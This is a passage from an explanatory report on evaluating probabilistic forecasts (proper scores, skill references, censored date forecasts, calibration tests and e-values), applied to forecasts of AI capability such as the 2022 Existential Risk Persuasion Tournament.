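The two scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster gave a probability of 2.3% to each of a thousand separate events, another gave 8.6%, and 5% of the events happened. The Brier score would favour 2.3% because it is closer to 5%. The logarithmic score would favour 8.6%, by 0.208 to 0.211 (lower is better), because it more heavily penalises a probability that is less than half the observed rate. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. A proper score guarantees only that the correct forecast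 ranks first in the long run, not that incorrect forecasts rank in any particular order. The organiser therefore has to choose the score before the outcomes are known.

### Skill depends on the reference forecast

A Brier score of 0.2 may be good on hard questions and poor on easy ones. Forecasters deal with this by comparing the score with that of a reference forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (average score of the forecasts / average score of the reference)

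This version assumes that a perfect forecast scores 0. Skill is then 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as good as the reference, and negative for a worse one. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) describes the skill score as the relative gain over a reference, and it can be computed from any of the scores above. IRI, for instance, publishes a skill score based on the ranked probability score for its current system's hindcasts.

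A very good forecast can have low skill. Suppose a winter has a 50% chance of being warm, 30% of being near normal and 20% of being cold, and a centre states exactly those probabilities. Its expected ranked probability score is 0.41. A reference forecast that gives each category a probability of one third has an expected score of 0.456, so the centre's skill is 0.10, even though nobody could have made a better forecast without knowing more about that winter.

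The verdict also depends on the reference. For the Olympiad, someone who assumed no change would have given 0%, because no AI system had reached gold before, and would have got a Brier score of 1. Against that reference, the specialists' forecast has a skill of 0.16. Against a coin toss it has a skill of −2.34. (The logarithmic score of the 0% reference is infinite, so it is no use as a comparison there.)

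WMO says that climate centres scoring forecasts by squared error should never use ordinary persistence as the reference, because it can be too easy to beat. Ordinary persistence assumes that the latest departure from normal will continue in full. If the correlation between one period and the next is r, and forecasting the long-run average gives a mean squared error of 1, persistence has an error of 2(1 − r). At r = 0.4 that is 1.2, so a forecast can beat persistence and still be worse than the average. WMO's alternative is damped persistence, which multiplies the latest departure by r. Its error is 1 − r², or 0.84 in this case, and it never does worse than the average.

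None of these references is hard to beat when the quantity has a strong trend, as AI measures do. Suppose an index rises by about 10 points a year, with some ups and downs, and a forecaster's one-year-ahead forecasts miss by 4 points on average.

| Reference forecast for next year | Its average miss | The forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the past five years | 30 | 0.87 |
| No change from this year | 10 | 0.60 |
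| Continued trend | 3 | −0.33 |

The forecaster did much better than forecasts of the average or of no change, but extending the past trend in a straight line would have done better still. The skill of 0.87 comes entirely from knowing that the index rises. Forecasters deserved credit for expecting a rise when others expected none, but once everyone knows about the trend, skill against a reference without one measures nothing of interest. Forecasts of a trending quantity should therefore be scored against a reference that includes the trend, which shows whether the forecaster knows anything more, such as when the trend will change.

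The reference forecast also has to be recorded in advance. A fair one fits the trend using only data available on the issue date, extends it to the target date, and bases its spread on the errors the same procedure made at the same lead time in the past. The spread matters because CRPS needs a distribution and the Brier score needs a probability, and because a trend line without a spread is overconfident.

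A forecast's measured skill also depends on the period used to fit the baseline trend. With METR's doubling times of 196 days (since 2019) and 131 days (since 2023), a five-hour horizon would grow to about 18 or 35 hours after one year. A forecast of 25 hours could therefore have positive or negative skill, depending on which trend is later chosen as the baseline. If there is real doubt about the right period, it is best to report skill against both.

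### Keeping lead times apart

WMO's rule of verifying each lead time separately matters even more where forecasters choose their own questions. Suppose one forecaster makes 90 forecasts a month ahead, with an average Brier score of 0.05, and 10 forecasts two years ahead, with an average of 0.25. Another makes 10 a month ahead, averaging 0.04, and 90 two years ahead, averaging 0.20. The second forecaster is better at both lead times but has a worse pooled score, 0.184 against 0.07, only because more of the second forecaster's questions were at the harder, two-year lead time.

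The same thing happens within a single question. On a platform where people update their probabilities every week, most forecasts move towards 0% or 100% as the deadline approaches, and an average score over the whole period credits forecasters for the easy final months. It is better to score the forecast that stood at fixed lead times, such as 24, 12 and 6 months, and report these scores separately. For forecasts started in March, ECMWF similarly calculates a separate correlation with the observations for each of the six months ahead.

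A skill score doesn't solve the problem if the reference forecast lacks a trend. In the invented index above, a no-change forecast misses by 10 points after one year and 20 after two. If the forecaster misses by 4 points after one year and 6 after two, skill against the no-change forecast rises from 0.60 to 0.70, even though the forecaster's error grew, because the reference's error grew faster. Someone who saw only the skill scores might conclude that this forecaster was especially good at long range.

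### Forecasts of when something will happen

Many AI forecasts are about dates, such as when an AI system will first do a certain job. When someone checks a set of these forecasts, some of the events will have happened and others will still be pending, or "right-censored" in statistical terms. Scoring only the events that have happened so far favours forecasters who expected early dates.

Taggart and colleagues show this by simulating 10,000 products that fail at random times. The time to failure has three random parts. One simulated forecaster knows the first two and gives the correct distribution for the third, which lasts a month on average. Another also knows the first two but assumes that the third lasts half a month. Over all 10,000 products, the correct forecaster has the better average CRPS, 0.495 against 0.576. But on the about 21% of products that have failed after four months,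 the forecaster who expects failure too soon scores better, 0.237 against 0.315.

The failures observed after four months are mostly the early ones, so a forecaster who is always biased toward early dates fits them well. Under this kind of scoring, a forecaster does best by giving the dates they would expect if the event were certain to happen before the check, even though the question didn't include that condition.

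Yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines have the same defect. "Will this happen before 2036?" can settle as "yes" in 2027 but as "no" only in 2036, so any such questions already settled in 2028 will all be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set for testing language models had settled early like this. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the evaluation.

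A small example shows two good remedies. Suppose that at the end of 2025 two forecasters, Early and Late, consider ten AI milestones. Early gives each milestone a 40% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened yet, and Late gives it 10%. By the end of 2028, three milestones have happened, one in each year, and seven are pending.

One remedy is to replace the date with yes-or-no questions about whether the milestone has happened by the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028. Early's probabilities are 40%, 64% and 78.4%, and Late's are 10%, 19% and 27.1%. Each question has a definite answer at the end of its year, so the Brier score works as usual. As the intervals get shorter, the sum of these scores approaches what Taggart and colleagues call the threshold-weighted CRPS, which is CRPS with the integral stopped on the day of the check.

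The other remedy keeps the date but gives pending events their own term in the logarithmic score:

- if the event happened at time t, the score is −ln f(t), where f(t) is the probability (or density) that the forecaster gave to that time
- if the event is still pending at time c, the score is −ln(1 − F(c)), where 1 − F(c) is the probability that it would not have happened by then

The survival probability, 1 − F(c), is 72.9% for Late (0.9³) and 21.6% for Early (0.6³), so the penalty for each pending milestone is 0.32 for Late and 1.53 for Early.

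| Method (average score, lower is better) | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score, only the three milestones that have happened | 1.43 | 2.41 |
| Brier score for the yearly questions, all ten milestones | 0.326 | 0.154 |
| Logarithmic score with survival probability, all ten milestones | 1.50 | 0.94 |

Scoring only the milestones that have happened puts Early well ahead. Both remedies correctly reverse that ranking, since three milestones out of ten is close to the 27% that Late expected by then and far from Early's 78%.

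For yearly data the two remedies are closely related. Late gives the third year a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, so its logarithmic score is the sum of the scores for "not in 2026", "not in 2027" and "yes in 2028". A scorer can therefore calculate the survival version without its formula, by asking every January whether a pending milestone will happen that year and adding up the logarithmic scores of the probabilities fixed at the outset.

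Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that the logarithmic score with survival probability is proper and show that several popular alternatives aren't. One of these, the survival-CRPS, stops the integral at the check for pending events but continues it past the check for events that have happened. A forecaster can therefore improve their score by moving all the remaining probability to just before the check. This adds almost nothing to the penalty for pending events and avoids the part after the check for events that have happened. In one constructed example, a false distribution scores 1.65 and the true one 3.88, where lower is better.

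The proof assumes that the date of the check gives no further information about when the event would happen. Checking every question on the same fixed date satisfies this assumption. Retiring a benchmark just as models near the top score breaks it, because the milestone is then recorded as pending when it was most likely to happen. The score then favours forecasters who expected late dates. If the check dates differ for reasons unrelated to when the event would happen, the logarithmic formula stays the same, but the other scores need weights for how likely a question is to be still under observation. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) derive these weights in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. In their experiments, a wrong forecast sometimes scored better than the correct one when the weights were calculated from the forecast itself.

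Some milestones may never happen, and both remedies allow for that. A forecaster can give probabilities that add up to 70% over all future years and leave 30% for "never", in which case the forecast has no average date. Taggart and colleagues prove that, even without a "never", no score can properly assess a forecast of the average date while events are pending, because two forecasters may give the same probabilities for every date up to the check and still have different averages. Medians and other percentiles don't have this problem, although a check in 2028 can only treat medians of 2035 and 2050 alike, as "after 2028".

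Rankings may also change with the date of the check. In the simulation, where lower scores are better, one forecaster had good information but expected failures too late, and another was well calibrated but had less information. The first scored better at six months (0.380 against 0.440), and the second scored better at twelve (0.920 against 0.943). An early ranking of AI date forecasts likewise reflects what people said about the early years, and the order may be different for later years.

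### Grading only the surprises

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that grading forecasters only on extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration. Newspapers graded this way after the 2008 financial crisis, when they celebrated the economists who had predicted it. Few counted how many other crises the same economists had predicted. In the paper's simulation, a quantity varies around a shifting average. One forecaster knows the current average and states the correct distribution. Another, the "extremist", states the same distribution shifted up by two and a half times the quantity's overall standard deviation.

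| Average CRPS | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Extremist forecast | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores very badly over all outcomes but wins on the highest 5%, and the logarithmic score gives the same two rankings. A forecaster who expects to be graded only on the highest outcomes therefore has to choose between stating honest probabilities and scoring well.

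If a yes-or-no forecast is scored only when the event happens, its Brier score is always (1 − q)², where q is the forecast probability, so the best answer is 100% every time. Lerch and colleagues explain that when outcomes are weighted differently, the best strategy is to multiply the honest probabilities by those weights and rescale them to add up to 100%. Dropping ordinary outcomes gives them a weight of zero. The advantage of exaggerating is largest when the outcome is hard to predict. If a forecaster with the correct distribution can predict nearly everything, one who exaggerates the chance of extremes scores worse even on the extreme cases.

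The Olympiad comparison has this flaw. People discuss that question because the result was a surprise, and anyone who had put 60% on every AI milestone in the tournament would have beaten both groups on it. To tell whether the group that gave 8.6% had better judgement than the group that gave 2.3%, or just tended to give higher numbers, we would have to look at the questions where AI fell short, which rarely make the news. Collecting only failed predictions of rapid progress is the same mistake in the other direction, because it rewards whoever always says "no".

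It is fine to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by checking every forecast of at least 80%. Someone who cares mainly about extreme outcomes can also use the threshold-weighted CRPS with the weight on high values of x. This score averages over every case but evaluates only the probabilities the forecast gave that the value would be at most x, for high x. With that score, the correct forecast in the simulation gets 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. The weighting may be unnecessary, because when Lerch and colleagues compared tests for telling a correct forecast from a wrong one, the ordinary logarithmic score over all the cases generally did at least as well as the weighted scores.

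## Testing calibration with few and related outcomes

A score shows which of two forecasters did better, but not whether a reader should treat the next "70%" as a 70% chance. That depends on calibration, which meteorologists check with a reliability diagram. The diagram isn't very informative without enough outcomes, and collecting them takes a long time, particularly when they share causes, as the outcomes of AI forecasts usually do.

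### Drawing the diagram

1. Take all the settled yes-or-no forecasts issued at one lead time.
2. Group them by stated probability, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
3. For each group, work out the average stated probability and the share of events that happened.
4. Plot the share (vertical axis) against the average (horizontal axis), and write the number of forecasts next to each point.
5. Draw the diagonal, where the two are equal, with a band around it showing how far a calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance.

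Mason uses an invented ten-year record as an example. In five of the years a centre gave an 80% chance of above-median rainfall, which occurred in three of them. In the other five the centre gave a 20% chance, and above-median rainfall occurred in two. The diagram has one point at 80% stated and 60% observed, and another at 20% stated and 40% observed. Between them the stated probability rises by 60 percentage points and the observed frequency by 20, so the line through them has a slope of 1/3. Forecasts are overconfident when the slope is below 1, as it is here, and underconfident when it is above 1.

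With more varied probabilities, the calibration diagram depends on where the boundaries between groups of forecasts fall. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, criticise the usual diagram for this instability and choose the groups from the data instead. Their method sorts the forecasts by stated probability and merges neighbours whenever the lower one has the higher observed frequency. If forecasts of 55%, 60% and 65% turn out yes, no and yes, the first two merge into a group with a frequency of 50%, and the third stays at 100%. The resulting line can never slope downwards, so a forecaster gets a flat line if the events they rated more likely happened less often than those they rated less likely.

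### Splitting the Brier score

The same groups split the Brier score into three terms. Suppose there are N forecasts, of which nₖ state the probability pₖ. Let oₖ be the share of those events that happened and ō the share over the whole record. Then

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The second is resolution, and higher is better. The third, called uncertainty, depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen. The split is exact if every forecast in a group states the same probability. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) applies a similar split to solar flare forecasts and notes that it works for any proper scoring rule.

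Mason compares three sets of forecasts for the same ten years:

| Forecasts | Stated | Observed | Calibration term | Resolution term | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 20% | 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| B | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| C | 60% and 40% | 100% and 0% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

C has the worst calibration but by far the best score, because above-median rain came every time C said 60% and never when C said 40%. A scores worse than a forecaster who says 50% every year, which gives a score of 0.25. Mason thinks it would be wrong to discard A for that reason, since above-median rain was more common when A's probability was high. A user who knew A's record could read every 80% as 60% and every 20% as 40%, which would give the same forecasts as B.

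The resolution term has a limitation too, because it doesn't show whether events happened more often after higher forecasts. If rain came 20% of the time after a forecast of 80%, and 80% of the time after a forecast of 20%, the term would be 0.09, the same as for a perfectly calibrated forecaster using those two probabilities. It therefore has to be read together with the slope. For short records, Mason favours a simpler measure that needs no groups. It compares every year when the event happened with every year when it didn't, and gives the percentage of pairs in which the first had the higher forecast probability, counting a tie as half. A and B both get 60%, C gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%.

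### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who always states the event's overall frequency, or base rate, is perfectly calibrated. The centre that forecasts 33% every year is an example. Its diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, and its resolution term is zero.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a papal election among 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because the 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time. But the second forecaster's Brier score is better, 0.0085 against 0.0099, because the gain in resolution (0.0019) is larger than the loss in calibration (0.0005).

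Nobody knows the base rate for AI questions in advance, because it depends on how hard the question writers made the thresholds. A forecaster can still be perfectly calibrated without any skill if the set pairs each question with its opposite ("will the score pass 80%?" and "will it stay at or below 80%?"), because exactly half of the questions then settle as "yes" and the forecaster can answer 50% every time. A claim of good calibration should therefore come with the resolution term, or at least with a count of how often the forecaster gave a probability far from the base rate.

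### Forecasts of numbers

Many AI forecasts give a range instead of a probability. The basic test of these ranges is coverage, which means that about 80% of outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals. A calibrated forecaster would still capture six or fewer outcomes out of ten about 12% of the time, so ten intervals can only expose gross overconfidence. The direction of the misses also helps with diagnosis. Four outcomes above the range suggest that the forecaster expects too little progress, while two on each side suggest that the ranges are too narrow. As with the base-rate trick, a forecaster can score well on coverage without being informative, by giving absurdly wide intervals four times out of five and absurdly narrow ones otherwise.

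If the forecast is a full distribution, each outcome yields more information than a hit or a miss. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that the forecast gave to a value at or below the one that occurred. If a forecaster's 90th percentile for METR's time horizon is 40 hours and the value turns out to be 40 hours, the PIT is 0.9. For calibrated forecasts, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is roughly flat. Other shapes point to particular faults:

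- values piled up near 1 mean that outcomes were usually higher than forecast, and near 0 that they were lower
- a U shape means that the distributions were too narrow
- a hump in the middle means that they were too wide

Climate centres use the rank of the observed value among an ensemble's runs, which works the same way. For surveys that ask only for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, one can calculate the share of outcomes that fall in each of the four ranges these define and compare the shares with the expected 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%.

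Wrong forecasts can still produce a flat PIT histogram. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a forecaster who always mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors cancel, so the PIT values are uniform.

### Five categories for seasonal forecasts

Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, used the slope of the reliability diagram to answer a question from a UK government report about how good seasonal forecasts are on a scale of 1 to 5. They used hindcasts for 1981–2010 from System 4, ECMWF's seasonal forecasting system at the time, with 51 runs for each summer (June to August) and winter (December to February). For 21 land regions, they compared the forecast probability that a season would fall in the warmest, coldest, wettest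 or driest third with how often that happened.

They fitted a straight line through each diagram, giving more weight to points based on more forecasts. Then they drew 1,000 random samples from the hindcasts, refitted the line to each one, and took the range containing the middle 75% of the slopes.

| Category | Range of slopes | Weisheimer and Palmer's label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Includes 1 and lies entirely in the area of positive skill | Perfect | Warm winters in the Sahel |
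| 4 | At least 0.5, but doesn't include 1 | Still very useful | Wet summers in East Africa |
| 3 | Above zero, but fits neither 4 nor 5 | Marginally useful | Dry winters in West Africa |
| 2 | Can't be told from zero | Not useful | Dry summers in southern Europe |
| 1 | Negative | Dangerously useless | Dry summers in northern Europe |

The figure of 0.5 comes from splitting the Brier score into calibration and resolution terms. If the points lie on a line of slope s through the base rate, and V is the variance of the stated probabilities, the calibration term is (1 − s)²V and the resolution term is s²V. The forecasts beat the base rate only when the resolution term is larger, which requires s to be above 0.5. Mason's forecaster A has a slope of 1/3 and a V of 0.09, which gives the 0.04 and 0.01 in the table above.

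Temperature forecasts did well. Category 4 was the most common, no region fell into category 1, and only forecasts of cold winters in northern Asia fell into category 2. Most of the tropics rated 4 or 5, and the Sahara rated 5 for warm and cold events in both seasons. Forecasts of Europe's winter temperatures rated only 3. For rainfall, the most common category was 3, followed by 5, with good ratings for Central America, northern South America and South-East Asia. But some rainfall forecasts were worse than having no forecast. In northern Europe, dry summers happened less often when the forecasts gave them a higher probability, and parts of North America also fell into category 1.

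An inverse relation like that does harm if people act on it. Weisheimer and Palmer describe a farmer who switches crops whenever the forecast chance of a wet season exceeds 80%. If those seasons turn out wet only half the time, the benefit of switching may disappear. Weisheimer and Palmer put less weight on how often a centre's forecasts depart from the 33% base rate. A centre that mostly issues the base rate could rate 5 with a skill score near zero, provided its few other forecasts are reliable. A centre that always issues the base rate would rate 2 despite perfect calibration, because its forecasts are not misleading but not useful.

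The ratings are less precise than their names suggest. A 75% range misses the true slope about a quarter of the time, so forecasts unrelated to the outcomes would fall in category 1 by chance about one time in eight. A good system can also get a lower rating as its record grows, because more data narrows the range and makes it more likely to exclude a slope of exactly 1. ECMWF still uses the same approach in a quality assessment of SEAS5, the successor to System 4, and advises reading the result alongside sharpness, discrimination and resolution.

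Lead time matters here too. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Reliability of Seasonal Forecasts*, Palmer and Weisheimer (2012) found a negative slope for forecasts of wet summers in central North America that started on 1 May. The same forecasts rated 5 for the month of May alone.

### How many questions it takes

"30 years is not a large sample", Weisheimer and Palmer write, and they had many places to look at in each of those years. Suppose that an AI forecaster says 70% on a set of questions whose true frequency is 85%. How many independent questions would someone need to notice? The usual approximation is

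n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true frequency. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error if it exists. For 70% and 85% the answer is 64.

| True frequency when the forecaster says 70% | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 34 |
| 85% | 64 |
| 80% | About 150 |
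| 75% | About 640 |

These questions all received forecasts of about 70%. A forecaster who uses the whole scale needs that many questions in every group, or has to assume that the error follows a simple pattern, as Weisheimer and Palmer do by fitting a straight line. With only ten questions at 70%, a calibrated forecaster will see between five and nine come true about 92% of the time. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 85% of the time will usually fall in the same range. A diagram that "looks well calibrated" with ten forecasts per point is therefore weak evidence of calibration.

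### Questions that rise and fall together

The numbers above assume independent questions, but AI questions often depend on the same few models. If each pair of n outcomes has the correlation ρ, the uncertainty in their average is as large as that of a smaller number of independent outcomes, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 40 questions with a correlation of 0.2, this is 40 / 8.8, or about 4.5.

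A correlation of 0.2 might come from uncertainty about the pace of AI progress. Suppose that progress over the next two years will be either fast or slow, with equal chances, and that each question has a 90.5% chance of "yes" if it is fast and a 49.5% chance if it is slow. A forecaster who doesn't know the pace correctly gives all 40 questions a 70% chance. About 36 come true if progress is fast, and about 20 if it is slow. A total of 28, which would match the 70% forecast on the diagram, is unlikely in either case. More than four times out of five, this forecaster would fail a standard calibration test that treats the questions as independent.

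Adding questions doesn't solve this, because the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With a correlation of 0.2, it never exceeds 5. To reach the 64 needed above, the average correlation would have to be below 1/64, or about 0.016. Asking more forecasters doesn't help either, because two thousand experts who answer the same 40 questions are still scored against one set of outcomes. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in large-ensemble subseasonal forecasts* (2024) makes the same point about climate models. An apparent fault in a set of forecasts might come from the particular sample of observations. All the comparisons share that uncertainty, and more runs don't reduce it.

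The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a single batch of questions can't confirm it. If 36 out of 40 come true, the forecaster may have been too cautious or progress may have been unexpectedly fast, and telling these apart takes several batches from different periods. Paleka and colleagues recommend this, and add that the forecast dates must differ as well as the settlement dates, so that a large event such as an election is still undecided in only one of the periods. Even that may not be enough for an event like the COVID-19 pandemic, which they say is likely to affect nearly every question about the world. Until there are several periods, reporting the effective sample size for a range of correlations, say 0.05 to 0.3, is more honest than picking one. For 40 questions, the effective sample size falls from about 14 to about 3 across that range.

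### What pooling adds and what it hides

Climate centres compensate for short records by pooling forecasts. The diagrams in IRI's *Seasonal Climate Hindcast Verifications* combine forecasts from every start month in 1991–2020 and every land point on a one-degree grid. IRI treats the tropics (within 30 degrees of the equator) separately and groups the probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points. Mason says that meaningful diagrams of seasonal forecasts usually need pooling over large areas. Grid cells shrink towards the poles, and a one-degree cell at 60 degrees latitude covers half the area of one at the equator. He warns that centres must therefore weight cells by area or sample fewer of them near the poles.

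The points in such a diagram provide much less evidence than the same number of independent points would. Forecasts that start a month apart share two of their three target months, and neighbouring places have similar weather. Manzanas, Torralba and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of pooling places, using forecasts from SEAS5 and System 4 in 42 land regions. Their reliability estimates changed with the number of years and the number of runs, but much less with the number of points pooled within a region of similar climate. For AI forecasts, adding ten coding benchmarks from the same year would probably add little evidence, as adding ten grid points from the same region does for weather.

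Pooling is reasonable in climate work partly because the event has the same meaning everywhere. A season in the warmest third has a base rate of one in three in both Norway and Kenya, and the same model produces both forecasts. But regional ratings differ widely, and a pooled rating can differ from the ratings of its parts. Palmer and Weisheimer gave a rating of 5 to sea temperature forecasts for both the western and the eastern tropical Indian Ocean, but a 4 to those for the whole basin.

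AI questions from different subjects have less in common. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of 20 outcomes about benchmark scores and 20 about adoption by businesses. Eighteen of the benchmark outcomes and ten of the adoption outcomes happen. The pooled record is 28 out of 40, or 70%, so the point on the calibration diagram falls on the diagonal. Yet the forecaster was 20 percentage points too low on benchmarks and 20 too high on adoption, which would matter to somebody planning around either. If the questions were independent, chance would produce so large a gap between the groups only about 1% of the time.

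Drawing a separate diagram for each subject leaves too few outcomes in each, and this trade-off is unavoidable. A sensible compromise is to fix a small number of groups before any question settles, report the number of outcomes in each, and give pooled results only as a supplement. Anyone who divides the record after seeing it can nearly always find a subject in which the forecaster did badly.

### Resampling in blocks

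Weisheimer and Palmer's resampling is an example of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing outcomes from the record at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result. Drawing outcomes one at a time treats them as independent. The block bootstrap keeps related outcomes together by drawing them in whole groups, such as the outcomes for all places in one year or for all AI questions that settled in the same half-year.

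Suppose a forecaster gave 70% to ten questions in each of four half-years, and ten, nine, five and four of them came true, for a total of 28 out of 40. Resampling individual questions gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, while resampling whole half-years gives about 13. The second figure is still too low because four half-years show only part of the variation between half-years. The usual correction raises it to 15, about the same as for ten independent questions.

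The correction does little to solve the problem of having few blocks. Four blocks allow only 35 different samples, so the ends of a 95% interval depend on a handful of combinations. The blocks also have to be long enough to contain the shared cause. If fast progress lasts two years, neighbouring half-years are also related, and the true uncertainty is even larger.

### Checking the record as it grows

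People usually check a forecasting record before it is complete, but an ordinary significance test is valid only if the tester fixes the number of outcomes in advance. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first alarm, will wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster about 19% of the time. Waiting until the end can hide miscalibration, as Arnold and colleagues point out. If forecasts are too high in the first half and too low in the second, the errors cancel and the final histogram looks flat.

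One solution uses e-values, which work like the winnings from a series of bets. The tester starts with 1 unit of capital and bets against the forecaster at odds that would be fair if the forecasts were calibrated. Suppose the forecaster says 70% and the tester suspects 85%. If the event happens, the tester's capital is multiplied by 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21. If it doesn't, it is multiplied by 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. If 70% is right, the expected factor is 0.7 × (0.85/0.70) + 0.3 × (0.15/0.30) = 1, so the tester can't expect to gain.

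If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance that such a tester's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The tester can therefore reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20. (In general, the threshold is 1/α for significance level α.) If the true frequency is 85%, the capital grows by about 6% per question on average and takes roughly 50 questions to reach 20. This is no worse than the 64 questions the fixed test needs, but it assumes the tester guessed the true frequency exactly.

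In practice the tester has to learn what to bet on from the outcomes so far. In simulations with 360 outcomes, Arnold and colleagues found that e-values detected errors about as often as established tests if the tester could stop when the e-value first crossed the threshold, and less often if only the final value counted. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) presents a version for yes-or-no forecasts, the kind most AI tournaments use, but it too detects errors less often than the classical test it replaces.

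The clearest demonstration comes from daily weather forecasts at 22 German stations, checked over about five years. For one-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at Schwerin, the PIT histogram looks nearly flat and the final e-value is close to zero. Yet by the end of 2011 the e-value had passed 10 million, overwhelming evidence against calibration. The forecasts' bias then reversed direction. The bets behind the e-value were based on the old bias, so they lost heavily. A falling e-value may therefore mean that the error has changed, not that the forecasts have improved. For this reason, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends plotting e-values over time to find periods that need a closer look.

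Each of those stations supplied about 1,900 days of data. AI forecasters have much less, and their questions often settle in related batches. The tester can average the factors within a batch and multiply the capital once by the result, because an average of e-values is a valid e-value however closely related they are. Multiplying the factors together would count one surprise several times. The forecaster must also issue each batch after the previous one has settled. With the bet described above, even a batch in which every predicted event happens multiplies the capital by only 1.21. Reaching 20 takes 16 such batches in a row, or four years at one batch a quarter.

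Long lead times slow the test further, because the forecaster issues new forecasts before the old ones resolve. Arnold and colleagues divide the record into separate series whose forecasts don't overlap, then average the results. Monthly forecasts made two years ahead require 24 such series, each with one outcome every two years, so ten years of forecasts would give each series about five outcomes. The threshold for rejecting calibration also rises from 20 to about 173.

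## How forecasts of AI capability have done so far

The most frequently cited records of AI forecasts usually contain fewer than twenty settled outcomes about AI, and many of those outcomes depend on the same few models. Such records can reveal a large error and sometimes its direction, but they can't show whether events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It takes about 64 independent outcomes to detect that the true rate is 85% instead.

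### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. They included superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

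By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
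| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages of 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the specialists are probably the chances they gave to results at least this good, in which case a calibrated group would average 50% in the long run. If the four outcomes were independent, such a group would average 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25. If a single cause drove all four, those chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The real chances are somewhere in between, because better language models raised all the scores. This is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress, and weaker evidence that the specialists did.

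Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did not beat either of two simple formulas. One formula assumed no change, and the other extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula and no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

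The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple formulas do well on such questions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about AI in particular, where a forecast of no change would have missed all four results in the table.

Participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air that year. So the low AI forecasts probably didn't come from general pessimism about technology.

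The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The tournament therefore provides no evidence that better forecasters were either more or less worried about catastrophe. It doesn't prove that short-range accuracy is irrelevant, though, because an accuracy score based on 38 questions is noisy, which would hide a modest correlation.

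### Forecasts for the end of 2025

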